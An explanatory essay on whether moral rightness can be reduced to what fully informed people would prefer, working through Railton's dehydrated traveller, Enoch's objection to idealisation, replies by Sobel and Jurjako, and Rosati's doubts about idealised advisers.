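# Can moral rightness be reduced to what informed people would prefer?

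## What it means to reduce rightness to informed preference

Some moral philosophers hold that an act is right because the people it affects would prefer it, or agree to it, if they knew all the relevant facts. This is an ethical theory about which acts are right. It is also a theory in metaethics, the study of what moral claims are about, because its defenders want to show that rightness consists entirely in facts about what people would want.

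The account appeals to what people would want, rather than what they do want, because actual wants "frequently reflect ignorance, confusion, or lack of consideration", as Railton (1986) puts it in *Moral Realism*. We often find this out only with hindsight. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, give the example of a very thirsty person who wants to drink a glass of liquid soap because she thinks it is lemonade. Drinking it would do her no good, and she would stop wanting it if she knew what it was. Ignorance can also keep people from wanting something that would benefit them. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, supposes that he would love pineapple but has no desire for it because he has never tasted it. Eating some would still benefit him.

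Most philosophers who tie a person's good to her preferences have moved from actual preferences to informed ones. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, whether or not she acts on it. An informed preference is one she would have if she knew the relevant non-moral facts fully and vividly and made no errors of reasoning. Her idealised self is the imagined version of her who meets these conditions.

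That definition requires vivid knowledge because a smoker can recite the statistics on lung disease without understanding what the disease is like. The facts have to be non-moral because otherwise the theory is circular. If the idealised self already knows which acts are right, saying that the right acts are the ones she would choose does not help explain rightness. The ban on errors of reasoning excludes, for instance, someone who prefers pie to cake, cake to ice cream and ice cream to pie, so that whichever she gets, she would rather have one of the others.

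Philosophers disagree about how much information is enough, and their labels vary. In *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, Fumagalli (2025) reserves "informed" for preferences based on accurate information and considered judgement, even if that information is incomplete. He calls fully informed preferences "ideal" and thinks a theory of welfare built on them is untenable.

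### One person's good and what is right

The soap and the pineapple concern a person's good, meaning what benefits that person, rather than rightness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Theory* (2022) observes that many people intuitively distinguish prudence, which concerns one individual's well-being, from morality, which governs our dealings with one another. Someone could know exactly what would benefit each of her neighbours and still not know what she ought to do, because what benefits one of them may harm another. Theorists in this tradition therefore usually define a person's good first and then use it to define rightness. Railton, for example, defines a person's good by what an idealised self would want for him, then defines rightness by counting everyone's interests equally.

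The second step needs a way to turn many people's preferences into one verdict, which the first step does not supply. Suppose that thirty households on a street want a party to run until two in the morning, and that one neighbour, a nurse with an early shift, wants it to stop at ten. Suppose also that everyone knows exactly how good the party will be and how tired the nurse will be, and that nobody's preference changes. There are three main ways to reach a verdict from these thirty-one preferences.

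One option is to add the preferences up. If each household's preference for the late party has a strength of 1 and the nurse's preference against it has a strength of 10, the party comes out ahead by 20 and is the right choice. If her preference has a strength of 40, the party loses by 10. Adding preferences requires a common scale for comparing their strength across people, and a decision about how much weight each person gets. Fumagalli, who defends a theory of individual welfare, largely leaves both problems aside as extra complications of social evaluation. The economist John Harsanyi tackled them directly by asking what someone would choose without knowing whose place she would occupy.

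Another option is to call an act right only if everyone would consent to it. The nurse would refuse, so the late party is wrong. But the thirty households would refuse to stop at ten, so stopping at ten is wrong too, and the street has no permissible option. Defenders of unanimity can avoid this result by asking people to agree on a general rule (two late parties a year, say) instead of on each evening separately. Or they can ask what each person has sufficient reason to accept, whatever she actually wants, as some Kantians do.

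The remaining option replaces the thirty-one people with one idealised judge, fully informed and impartial, whose reaction settles the question. Roderick Firth's "ideal observer" is the standard example. The answer then depends on how the judge is described, because two well-informed judges who both have some claim to be impartial can disagree. One who sympathises equally with everybody may add up everyone's losses, while one who is moved most by the largest individual loss will side with the nurse.

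Utilitarians use this method of adding up. They hold that the right act is the one that produces the most good overall, with each person's good counting equally. Jeremy Bentham, the most famous early utilitarian, took the good to be pleasure. Preference utilitarians take it to be the satisfaction of preferences, usually informed ones. On both versions, an act is wrong when some alternative would have done more good, and no kind of act, such as lying or breaking a promise, is ruled out in advance. The nurse's lost sleep counts in full, but the benefit to the party-goers can outweigh it if there are enough of them.

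Immanuel Kant's ethics starts from the categorical imperative, a requirement that binds people whatever they want. One version of it, the formula of humanity, tells us to treat people never merely as means but always also as ends. Consent matters to Kantians because someone who can accept or refuse takes part in what happens to her and is not just a tool in somebody else's plan. They disagree about whether the consent that counts is the consent she actually gives, the consent she is in a position to give or withhold, or the consent she would have sufficient reason to give. None of these is the same as satisfying her preferences, and a Kantian may well agree with a utilitarian about what to do while rejecting the utilitarian's reason.

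Most of the ideas behind informed-preference theories date from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, David Hume derived moral distinctions from the approval and disapproval that spectators feel when they contemplate a character or an action. He also gave reason a role, and in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* he suspected that "reason and sentiment concur in almost all moral determinations and conclusions". Adam Smith asked how conduct would look to an impartial spectator, a forerunner of Firth's observer. John Stuart Mill appealed to the judgment of people acquainted with both of two options, and Sobel traces the modern accounts of well-being to that test. Henry Sidgwick then came close to the present formula. In *Methods of Ethics* he considered defining a man's future good on the whole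 as what he would now desire if he accurately foresaw and adequately imagined all the consequences of every course open to him, though he immediately remarked on how elaborate this definition was.

### What kind of claim a reduction is

To reduce rightness to informed preference is to claim that an act's being right is nothing more than a fact about what informed people would prefer. *Realism Moral* (2014) mentions several such proposals for value in general. They identify a thing's value with its pleasantness, with the fact that somebody prefers it, with the fact that somebody prefers it and still would if fully informed, or with the fact that an impartial spectator would approve of it. A proposal of this kind can mean two quite different things.

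The bolder claim is that "right" means "what informed people would prefer", as "bachelor" means "unmarried man". That looks false, because the nurse can accept that informed preferences, added together, favour the late party and still ask whether holding it is right. She can ask this without misunderstanding the word "right", even if she gets the answer wrong.

The more modest claim is that two concepts pick out one property. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primary and Secondary Qualities* points out that being water is the same as being H2O, yet a person can have the concept of water without having the concept of H2O. Railton makes this kind of claim when he offers what he calls "reforming naturalistic definitions" of goodness and rightness. He concedes that anyone can still ask whether an act that fits the definition is really right. He argues that no definition can close such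 a question, because definitions can't be proved or disproved, but we can judge how well they work. A good definition is clear and not circular, and it expresses something we can recognise as rightness. It links what is right to what would motivate people who were willing to examine their conduct. It should also contribute to well-supported explanations of how people and societies behave.

Railton expects his definitions to clash with some of our moral intuitions, so one counterexample does not refute them, though it does make them harder to accept. If a theorist calls a monstrous act right because informed people would have preferred it, it is hard to see why anyone should keep using the word "rightness" for the property the theorist has defined.

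### Constituting and tracking

Suppose an act were right if and only if the people it affected would prefer it when fully informed. It still would not follow that rightness reduces to informed preference. The preferences might make the act right (constitute its rightness), or they might only be a reliable sign that it was right already (track its rightness).

Plato drew this distinction in *Euthyphro* (Project Gutenberg), where Euthyphro accepts a definition of the holy as what all the gods love. Socrates asks whether the gods love it because it is holy, or whether it is holy because they love it. Euthyphro answers that they love it because it is holy, and Socrates replies that he has then named an attribute of holiness, not its essence. Neither doubts that the gods love all and only holy things, but they are asking which fact explains the other. Reducing rightness to informed preference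 requires that acts be right because informed people would prefer them.

The philosopher David Enoch has turned this into an objection, which Sobel sets out. We change the battery in a watch because there is a correct time for it to show. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a fresh battery would improve nothing. Enoch asks why we should correct people's preferences with information unless there is already a fact about what is good or right that the corrected preferences can detect.

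Sobel replies by comparing full information to the precautions we take in an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we cleanse her palate between samples and vary the order, so that she responds to the flavour itself and not to a lingering taste such as toothpaste. We can do this without assuming that she has a correct favourite apart from what she likes. Full information does the same for larger choices. A desire that depends on a mistake about an option is, in a sense, not a desire for that option as it really is. Information corrects the mistake by showing what the option would be like, which is a non-moral fact.

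Sobel's reply seems to succeed as a defence of informed preference as an account of one person's good. Sobel thinks that it also carries over to accounts of a person's reasons for action, and that it is enough to show that Enoch's objection does not defeat every theory of this type. But the reply does less for rightness. A judge with perfect information would know how the late night feels to the nurse and to her neighbours, but not how to weigh one against the other. The judge could know every fact about the party and still be partial. Railton builds in impartiality because he thinks equal concern for everyone affected distinguishes moral assessment from other kinds. That may well be true, but it is a separate argument from Sobel's.

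In *Euthyphro Dilemma*, Miller reports a related dilemma from Russ Shafer-Landau for anyone who grounds morality in the responses of specially chosen agents. If we choose the agents by moral standards, such as fairness or kindness, then those standards already applied before the agents responded to anything. If we choose them without moral standards, nothing prevents their responses from clashing with our deepest moral convictions. Theorists who allow only non-moral information and good reasoning take the second option, so they are counting on informed people, or the method for combining their preferences, not to produce appalling verdicts.

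### The sufficiency claim and its converse

One way to test that bet is to isolate a simpler claim. The sufficiency claim is that an act is not wrong if everyone it affects would choose it when fully informed. It concerns hypothetical consent, which is permission people would have given under stated conditions, rather than actual consent.

One claim is that an act is permissible if everyone it affects would, fully informed, choose it. Its converse is that an act is wrong if anyone it affects would, fully informed, refuse it. A person can hold either claim without the other, though the two are easy to confuse. A fully informed shopkeeper would refuse to let a better shop open across the road. Most people think the rival does nothing wrong by opening, yet they can still agree that whatever everyone would choose is permissible. Someone else may believe that overriding an informed refusal is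 always wrong, and also that duelling is wrong even when both duellists are willing and their deaths would affect nobody else.

Of the three routes, requiring everyone's consent commits a theorist to both claims. Adding up preferences commits her only to the sufficiency claim, because if every person ranks an act at least as high as each alternative, no alternative can have a higher total. This assumes that she adds up the same preferences that guide people's choices. If she counts only preferences about a person's own life, an informed person might choose to sacrifice himself for a friend even though another act has a higher total. Appealing to an ideal observer commits her to neither claim, since an impartial judge might disapprove of something that all the participants would choose.

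If an act were wrong even though everyone it affected would choose it with full information, it would therefore count against both unanimity and straightforward adding. The street party is not an example, because the nurse would refuse. If the late party is still permissible, that shows only that an act can be permissible even when not everyone affected would choose it with full information.

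## The dehydrated traveller: from what a person would want to what is right

Lonnie is travelling in a foreign country and feels miserable. His stomach is upset, he is homesick, and he craves a tall glass of milk because it is familiar. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, which is common among tourists and hard to detect by introspection. Milk is hard to digest, so it would upset his stomach further and make the dehydration worse. Drinking plenty of clear fluids would soon help, even with the homesickness.

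Railton uses Lonnie to show how something can be good for a person who doesn't want it, appealing only to facts about that person and his surroundings. He then builds his account of rightness on this account of a person's good, so a flaw in his account of good may also affect his account of rightness.

### What Lonnie-Plus would want

Railton starts from ordinary wants, which he compares to tastes. Sugar tastes sweet to us because of its chemistry, how our tongues and brains work, and the conditions in which we eat it. In the same way, Lonnie's craving for milk depends on facts about him, about milk and about his situation. Railton calls these underlying facts the "reduction basis" of the craving.

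Lonnie's craving is a poor guide to his good because he doesn't know what is wrong with him. Railton therefore imagines an improved version of any actual person, A. This version, A+, has unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and complete, vivid knowledge of A's body, mind, history and circumstances, and of the laws of nature. (Whether anyone could become A+ is a separate problem.) We then ask A+ what he would want A to want if he were in A's actual condition.

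Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, and what will happen if he goes without them. Lonnie-Plus might therefore want Lonnie to want clear liquids, or at least to do something that gets him to drink them.

We ask what A+ wants for A, rather than what A+ wants for himself, because the two are in different positions. A+ already knows everything, so he has no wish to learn more, but he may well want A to go on learning. If we judged A's good by what A+ wants for himself, we would conclude that learning does A no good. Jurjako (2026), in *Revisiting Normative Reasons from a Naturalistic Point of View*, borrows another example from the philosopher Michael Smith. A squash player loses so badly that he wants to hit his opponent with his racket. A calm and rational version of him would walk over and shake the winner's hand. If the furious player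 tried to do the same, he might get close enough to hit her, so his rational self would advise him to leave the court politely. Smith recommends treating the idealised self as an adviser rather than an example to copy, and Railton already does this by asking what A+ wants for A.

Railton admits that A+ may find the question hard to answer. So much knowledge might change a person's psychology, and A+ may be unable to set aside his own outlook when he imagines being A again. Railton compares this to how asking people about their preferences can alter the preferences they report. He treats it as a measurement problem that calls for caution in judging what someone's interests are but doesn't show that they have none.

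According to Railton, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts such as his dehydration, his present tastes, his ability to acquire new ones and the effects of various drinks, not because Lonnie-Plus would want him to have them. These facts are the reduction basis for the claim that clear liquids are good for Lonnie, and they also explain why Lonnie-Plus would want what he wants for Lonnie. Railton compares this with radioactive decay. Suppose that an ideally informed physicist would give a one-in-five chance to a certain rate of decay in a sample of uranium. She would choose that figure because the laws of physics give the event that chance.

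Railton says that Lonnie has an "objective interest" in clear liquids because of these facts. He defines something as non-morally good for a person if and only if it would satisfy one of that person's objective interests. These interests can be instrumental, like Lonnie's in fluids, or intrinsic, meaning that the person has them without reference to any further interest.

The wants of A+ seem to track A's good rather than constitute it. But the theory still needs them to determine which facts matter to A's good. Most facts about Lonnie, such as his shoe size, have no bearing on his good. The ones that do are those that would lead Lonnie-Plus to want something for him.

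Railton's definition of a person's good has trouble with unselfish wants. Suppose that a fully informed man would want his actual self to give a kidney to a stranger. On this definition, the donation seems to be good for the donor, even though it looks like a sacrifice. Sobel observes that theorists have traditionally let only some informed desires count towards a person's good, partly to leave room for informed self-sacrifice, but that it has proved difficult to say which desires should count. The problem also affects rightness, because anyone who adds up people's interests would count the stranger's need twice, once as the stranger's interest and once as the donor's.

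### Learning from a bottle of 7-Up

Railton thinks we are entitled to believe in facts about what is good for people if those facts help explain what happens to us, much as an external world helps explain why our experience is so coherent. A definition that merely fits our intuitions is not enough for him. The facts must hold whether or not we believe in them, and must be able to influence what we think and do.

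Railton introduces a second traveller, Tad, who is in the same state as Lonnie but wants clear liquids and drinks them. Both men do what they want, but Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Railton attributes this to Tad's wants fitting his interests better, perhaps by luck or because he knew how to treat dehydration. The men's beliefs about their interests don't explain the difference, because Lonnie would still feel ill after drinking milk even if he were certain it was good for him.

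Someone might object that water and dehydration explain everything here, and that talk of Lonnie's "good" adds nothing. Railton replies that a successful reduction doesn't make the reduced thing useless. Physicists can explain chemical valence, the capacity of atoms to combine, by the structure of the atom, and chemists still use valence to explain reactions. But valence belongs to a powerful theory, and Railton accepts that he needs to show that interests could belong to one as well.

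His main suggestion is that people learn about their interests by trial and error. Suppose Lonnie gives in and drinks the milk. He soon feels much worse. Still longing for something familiar, he sees a 7-Up sign at a shop and drinks two lukewarm bottles. Within a few hours his mood improves. He drinks more that night and wakes up feeling much better. The next time he is ill abroad, he looks for 7-Up or, failing that, a local lime soda or mineral water. After several such trips, he actually wants clear drinks when he feels like this and is put off by the thought of milk, though he may never have worked out why.

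Railton calls this the "wants/interests mechanism". He supports it with a rough evolutionary argument that creatures who act mainly on their wants would not have survived long if meeting their basic needs had felt no better than neglecting them. If the mechanism exists, we should expect people to judge their own interests better than outsiders usually do, to improve with experience, and to agree most about basic needs, where they are most alike.

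The mechanism is unreliable, as Railton says. It works for Lonnie because he feels the effects within hours. A man whose diet will harm him in thirty years gets no such warning, and people can learn from their culture to want things that are bad for them. Railton thinks people commonly live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

Even when the mechanism works, it gives only limited support to Railton's definition. Lonnie's recovery fits the view that his good is whatever Lonnie-Plus would want for him, but it fits equally well with the view that his good is health, or pleasure. Railton concedes that his explanations are too general to decide between his theory and close rivals, including one on which a person's good is pleasure.

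### Why correct a person's wants at all?

In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch argues against all theories that make facts about value, reasons or morality depend on idealised responses. His watch analogy, described earlier, applies to Lonnie. If Lonnie's wants make things good for him, it seems his craving for milk should make milk good for him, leaving nothing for Lonnie-Plus to correct.

According to Sobel, Enoch thinks this leaves his opponents with a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count what people actually want, but a theory that does so gives hopeless verdicts. Counting idealised wants gives better verdicts, but the theorist needs a reason for idealising that doesn't assume there was already a right answer to find. Enoch considers four such reasons.

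The obvious reason to favour better-informed wants is that they are more accurate, but this is a good reason only for someone who thinks that wants track a good that exists independently of them.

Another possible reason for idealising is that it gives the right verdicts. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that people could in principle construct many theories that give the right verdicts, so a theory needs something else in its favour.

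The philosopher David Lewis made a better proposal, which appeals to how we already deliberate. When we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our wants more once we have done so. Enoch agrees that we do this, but he thinks the best explanation is that we believe, at least implicitly, that there are independent facts about value and that imagining things fully helps us find them. If so, the practice supports his view.

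The last proposal is to revise ordinary thinking. A theorist can accept that people assume independent values when they deliberate, argue that the assumption is false, and keep as much of the practice as can survive without it. Enoch concedes that his argument doesn't count against this answer, although he doesn't say that such a theory is otherwise sound. Sobel points out that many leading defenders of idealised wants, including Railton, offered their theories as revisions of this kind, which makes Enoch's conclusion weaker than it first appears.

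Railton might seem to have a second reply. The facts about Lonnie's body are there whether or not anyone imagines Lonnie-Plus, so perhaps Lonnie-Plus tracks them as a watch with a good battery tracks the time. But Lonnie's craving for milk also has a reduction basis in equally real facts about Lonnie. Enoch can still ask why the facts that would move Lonnie-Plus, rather than those that actually move Lonnie, determine what is good for Lonnie.

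Sobel's ice-cream tasting, described earlier, is meant to answer that question. Lonnie wants milk because he imagines it will settle his stomach, but real milk won't. Sobel adds that wants based on an accurate picture of their object form a natural group, which we can identify without first checking whether they favour things we approve of. He also doubts that anyone would choose full information in order to rig a theory, since we often can't tell whether a fully informed person would want what we had in mind.

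Sobel also disputes Enoch's assumption that actual wants are the natural starting point. These theories appeal partly because a person's good should not be alien to her, and Enoch thinks that only her actual wants can secure this. But visitors who ask local people where to eat don't regard the wants they will form on hearing the answer as alien, and people sometimes feel alienated from wants they have now. In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, Enoch did not accept Sobel's defence and continued to argue that philosophers who reduce normative facts to our responses usually count only some of our actual responses.

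Jurjako defends this privilege by comparing reasons for action with colours. On one influential view, grass is green because it looks green to ordinary people in normal light. Colour then depends on how people respond, yet people can still get colours wrong. Someone who sees a car under an orange street lamp may misjudge its colour and wait for daylight to check. Checking in daylight works, on this view, because how the car looks then determines its colour. Jurjako thinks the same holds for reasons, which he takes to depend on what a person would be disposed to do if she were rational. He thinks idealising makes sense wherever things can seem one way and be another, whether or not the facts depend on our responses.

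The comparison answers the watch analogy, because it describes a case where it makes sense to correct a response even though responses determine the facts. But it doesn't explain why full information should play the role of daylight. For that, Jurjako's defence needs something like Sobel's point about wanting a thing as it really is.

Jurjako also uses colour to support the revisionary answer. Perhaps we ordinarily take colours to be features objects have independently of us, and the science of vision gives us grounds to think otherwise. Attila Tanyi, commenting on Jurjako's work, objects that nothing very important changes when we revise our view of colour, whereas reasons might lose their authority altogether if we revised our view of them. Jurjako answers that he explains reasons in terms of rationality and doesn't try to explain rationality in wholly non-normative terms, so some authority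 remains. That reply doesn't much help a philosopher who wants a complete reduction. Railton has to rely on a thinner idea of rationality, on which a rational person takes effective means to her ends.

### A music festival next door

Lonnie's case is easier than it looks because he already wants to feel better and is mistaken only about how to do it. Some philosophers, including Donald Hubin, think information needs to correct only this kind of mistake. They count only what a person already wants for its own sake, and use the facts to work out how to get it. (Enoch replies that they too need a reason for counting some wants and ignoring others.) A theory like Railton's has to do more because it also covers what would be worth wanting for its own sake.

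Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton’s Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, tests the analysis on such a case. David is also miserable in a foreign country. He feels like turning on the radio, although only boring news is on, and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Zhuang supposes that listening to music is intrinsically good for David, so the idealised David would want him to go to the festival. Zhuang then asks how we could know this, or what explains it, and thinks that each available answer damages the theory.

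Zhuang argues that if we can't know what the idealised David would want, the theory depends on personal desires that nobody has explained. What is good for David then comes down to what David thinks is good for David, which is circular.

If we do know this because David is already a fan of music, then his good depends on his present state of mind, and Zhuang thinks it is not independent of him in the way Railton's realism requires. This answer also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it if they did.

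The remaining possibility is that we know because David would become a fan once fully informed. In that case, Zhuang argues, the theory lacks authority over the actual David. He may have no feeling for music, and it is odd to tell him that an evening he won't enjoy is good for him because somebody better informed would enjoy it.

The charge of circularity seems the weakest of the three. There can be a fact about what would suit David even if we don't know it, just as water was H2O before anybody knew any chemistry. Zhuang considers this reply and answers that the unexplained desires remain. But Railton asks what A+ would want, not what A+ believes to be good, and a want can depend on David's temperament and hearing without containing any belief about value. The definition would be circular if the idealised David relied on prior knowledge of his good, but nothing in Railton's description gives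 him any.

Railton also allows a person's good to depend on that person's psychology. He says that value of this kind exists only because human beings do. He requires only that facts about David's good not depend on what anyone thinks about them, and David's love of music is as much a fact as his weight.

Zhuang's worry about authority is harder to dismiss. Railton can answer part of it, because the idealised David has to imagine being the actual David, with the actual David's tastes and capacity to develop new ones. If the actual David would be bored at the festival and would stay bored, his idealised self has no obvious reason to want him to go. But suppose David would enjoy it and doesn't care what his idealised self would want. Railton answers that people who become vividly convinced that a desire would not survive full reflection generally feel this as a reason not to act on it. He admits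 that neither logic nor reason need require this adjustment, and that it may be "merely psychological". If a person's good has only this psychological authority, its authority will be strong for most people but absent for a few.

Zhuang's argument concerns a person's good and does not address what follows for morality. It matters for Railton's account of rightness, though, because the interests he counts in judging rightness are the ones he defines using A+. Railton also accepts that some people may have interests the rest of us find repulsive, and he counts those too.

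### Counting everyone's interests

We can't infer anything about what people ought to do for Lonnie from his need for fluids. To get from a person's good to rightness, Railton starts from the idea that moral judgement is impartial and equally concerned with everyone an act might affect. He calls this a social point of view and equates what is right with what is rational from that point of view. He notes that Kantians could accept this and understand rationality as making laws for oneself that hold for everyone, but he understands it as the effective pursuit of people's good. On his account, an act is therefore right if it would be rationally approved when everyone's interests counted equally and information was full and vivid. Acts and institutions can be more or less right, depending on how close they come to this standard.

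The result resembles utilitarianism, but Railton distinguishes it from the classical version because he doesn't assume that a single good, such as happiness, is behind everyone's interests.

Because Railton has no single good to measure, he needs another way to compare different people's interests. Suppose a shop has one bottle of water left. Lonnie wants it for his upset stomach, and a child with a high fever needs it too. Railton would have us ask whether, other things being equal, getting the water would matter more to us if we were Lonnie or if we were the child. He assumes that fully informed people would give fairly definite answers to such questions and would mostly agree.

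In this case they surely would. But suppose a town must either close a shrine that means everything to a few believers or give up a stretch of river that many anglers mildly enjoy. If an unbeliever pictures herself at the shrine but stays indifferent to religion, she underrates what the believers would lose. If she takes on their convictions, the shrine may seem more important than any river, and if she takes on an angler's outlook, it may seem to matter very little. It isn't clear which outlook she should have when she compares the two losses. Railton replies that we make a similar, though somewhat weaker, comparison whenever we choose between courses of action that would give us different desires. This lends his view some support, but in those cases the person who chooses is also the one who lives with the result.

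Railton also wants rightness to explain events, as Lonnie's interests explained his recovery. A person who neglects some of his interests is liable to become dissatisfied, and Railton claims that a society that discounts a particular group's interests is similarly liable to unrest, even where everyone believes the society to be just. Morale may fall and authority may weaken long before anyone changes their mind, and the discontent may help explain why people later come to think the society unjust. The unrest then pressures the society to take more account of the group. Railton's examples include rebellions against the feudal estates system and later movements for the vote, religious freedom and collective bargaining.

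He adds many qualifications. The members of a group may be too scattered or too frightened to act, or their upbringing may keep them from wanting what is in their interests. He doesn't claim that history moves steadily towards justice, since plantation slavery in the New World appeared late in world history and lasted hundreds of years. He calls his own historical sketches one-sided and simple-minded, and hopes only that they make the mechanism believable.

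A more serious doubt is whether unrest has much to do with counting people *equally*. Suppose that a tenth of the population goes on strike because the rest ignore its interests, and goes back to work once it has won enough. Nothing guarantees that the strike will end just when everyone's interests have equal weight. A group that controls the ports may win more than equal weight for its own interests. Railton recognises that children and future generations can't mobilise, and says that other people must come to treat their interests as part of their own. But then the pressure on a society depends on how much trouble people can cause and how much sympathy others have for them, and neither need match equal concern for everyone.

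Railton also concedes that his evidence is too general to distinguish a standard that simply maximises total good from one that also cares how the good is distributed. The nurse with thirty noisy neighbours might lose by the first standard and win by the second. We can't tell from the history of social unrest which standard is rightness, so equal counting has to rest on Railton's claim that impartial concern distinguishes moral judgement. This difficulty and the problem of comparing people's interests arise only for rightness, not for the question of what Lonnie should drink.

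### The knave

Hume described a "sensible knave" who keeps up a reputation for honesty but cheats whenever it is safe and profitable. Railton imagines him as perfectly clear-headed. The knave understands what justice is and how much it matters to other people, and he uses this knowledge to plan his frauds. He can agree that his attitude is unjust and then ask, "But what is that to me?"

Railton accepts that there may be no answer that would persuade the knave to be honest. He thinks a person has reason to do something when it would serve their ends, and honesty may not serve any of the knave's ends. Better information might not change this, since Knave-Plus, the fully informed version of the knave, would know exactly how the knave's victims suffer and might still want him to go on cheating.

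The knave's lack of concern for his victims can't make his cheating right, because rightness depends on everyone's interests, including theirs. Railton compares moral requirements to logical ones. A man may hold contradictory beliefs about two half-remembered acquaintances and have no good reason to spend weeks looking for the contradiction, but the beliefs are still contradictory. Railton adds that if moral duties applied only to people with a reason to obey them, anyone could escape them by having knavish desires.

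This keeps the verdict that the knave acts wrongly, but it gives up a common belief about wrongdoing. When we blame the knave, we usually think he is ignoring a reason he has, not only failing a test the rest of us care about. Kant would say that the categorical imperative binds the knave too. The revisionary answer to Enoch therefore gives up more when it is applied to rightness than when it is applied to a person's good. Little changes for Lonnie if he learns that his good depends on what he would want if he knew more, but a victim of the knave loses something more important if she learns that he had no reason to stop cheating her.

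Yifan Sun similarly objects to Jurjako that a successful revision should preserve the point of the practice, and that moral reasons may lose their point if they no longer bind people regardless of what they want. Jurjako replies that whether people would abandon morality on learning this is an empirical question, and that he knows of no studies on it. He suspects they would not, because human beings live in groups and most of them, most of the time, will find it reasonable to keep to widely shared norms.

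If doing right serves a person's ends only most of the time, a knave can still sometimes gain by doing wrong. Railton doubts that morality would seem any more significant to us if someone proved that being good benefits even people with thoroughly repugnant ends. He would rather we examine the social arrangements that set people's interests against each other, and change them so that doing right more often serves the ends people actually have.

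## Choosing between whole lives: whether anyone could be fully informed

Lonnie-Plus needs only a few facts about dehydration to advise Lonnie well, but choosing between whole lives requires knowing much more. Suppose Hannah is eighteen and has grown up in a remote religious farming village with few books and almost no visitors. She can stay and farm, or let an uncle pay for her to study medicine in a city. If she stays, she will be content, partly because she will never find out what else she could have done. If she leaves, she will love her work, and the village will come to seem unbearably small to her.

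On Railton's definition, leaving is better for Hannah if an idealised Hannah, who knew everything about both lives, would want the actual Hannah to leave. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that this approach is unworkable. He later defended idealisation against Enoch, but the two positions are compatible, because someone can think that information generally improves our wants and still doubt that we can make sense of a person who has all of it.

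### Hearing about a life and living it

The simplest way to inform the idealised Hannah is to give her a complete description of each life. Descriptions are enough for many choices, since people don't need to catch malaria to know they would rather avoid it. But Sobel doubts that descriptions can convey everything that matters in a choice between lives, because some things can be learned only by experience. Hannah has never been responsible for a stranger's life or felt lonely in a crowd, and she has little to compare these experiences with. She could memorise every true sentence about the doctor's life and still not know what living it would be like.

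Hannah couldn't learn what each life would be like for her by living them in turn and remembering them all, because memories of earlier lives would change her experience of later ones. If she lived as a doctor first, she would then farm in the village knowing what she was missing, and she couldn't have the contentment that depends on not knowing. If she farmed first, she would experience village life as it really would be, but she would arrive in the city with seventy years of memories that the actual Hannah wouldn't have. Adding more lives makes this worse, because only the first life is free of memories of the others, whatever the order.

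Sobel also considers a version with amnesia. The idealised Hannah forgets everything before each life begins, lives it as the actual Hannah would, and gets all her memories back at the end. This solves the problem of contamination, but she still has to judge the lives once her memories return. Now that she knows the alternatives, she may see the farmer's contentment as mere ignorance, or she may remember how peaceful she was and find the doctor's ambition rather silly. Her reaction will depend on her temperament at that point, and the requirement that she be fully informed doesn't specify what that temperament should be.

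Another question is which Hannah to idealise. Sobel calls this the problem of too many voices. Hannah at eighteen, the old farmer she could become and the old doctor she could become might each give different advice after learning everything.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well Being, and Reasonable Desires*, summarises an objection that Sobel shares with the philosopher Connie Rosati. The objection is that comparing two ways of experiencing something would require the idealised self to occupy conflicting points of view at the same time, which is impossible. Put like that, the objection seems to ask too much, because we can compare two flavours of ice cream by tasting one, then the other, and remembering. But whole lives may not be enough like flavours for us to compare them this way.

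### The adviser with no character of her own

Rosati thinks choosing between lives is unlike choosing between ice cream flavors. Norlin (1995), reviewing her article *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, explains that eating licorice ice cream doesn't give someone different tastes from the ones she would have had if she had chosen peach. But someone who could become either deeply attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly blind to them is deciding whether to develop certain sensibilities or stifle them. Normal people must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no independent personality left with which to prefer one.

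Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that trying to imagine such an adviser leads to vexing problems, not that the adviser is impossible. That seems right, but it doesn't rescue the theory. A defender needs an adviser who has a definite preference and can be coherently described. If she keeps her own character, it may determine her preference before the information can affect it, and if she has no character, it is hard to see why she would prefer anything.

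Rosati also questions why Hannah should listen to the adviser, even if such an adviser is possible. For example, suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. To understand how much this hurts them, her idealised self must be able to empathise with them. If the actual woman has no empathy, she may be unmoved by what this gentler self wants for her, just as someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her recommends it.

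Railton's idealised self is only an adviser, so he needn't recommend what he enjoys himself. But becoming informed may change what a person wants for someone else. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems. That informed self might think a life without mathematics is hardly worth living, and advise the labourer accordingly.

Rosati assumes that a person's good must be able to move her, at least in the sense that she would care if she learned that her informed self wanted something for her. Hannah might answer that the informed self is "not really her". Rosati isn't sure how much this proves. She allows that the informed self needn't be the same person as Hannah in the ordinary sense, as long as it addresses the concerns that made Hannah want better information. As Shemmer reports it, she still worries that so much change might give the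 informed self repugnant traits, and that we couldn't be sure it hadn't. Norlin treats whether ordinary people would care what such a self wanted as an empirical question.

Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, and so can't properly handle questions about what kind of person to be. Someone may hold ideals that conflict with most of what currently drives her. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) answers that we can count her ideals among her motivations. This helps with the tactless woman only if she already wishes she were kinder, because her gentler self's preferences then reflect something she cares about.

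### Different ways of learning the same facts

Two further objections concern how the idealised self gets her information. Don Loeb pointed out in 1995 that repeating an experience can change our reaction to it, leaving us bored, bitter or indifferent. The idealised Hannah may long for the doctor's life after reviewing it once, but be tired of hospitals after the fortieth review. Amnesia between reviews would prevent the boredom, but the result would then depend entirely on the final judgement she makes after her memories return.

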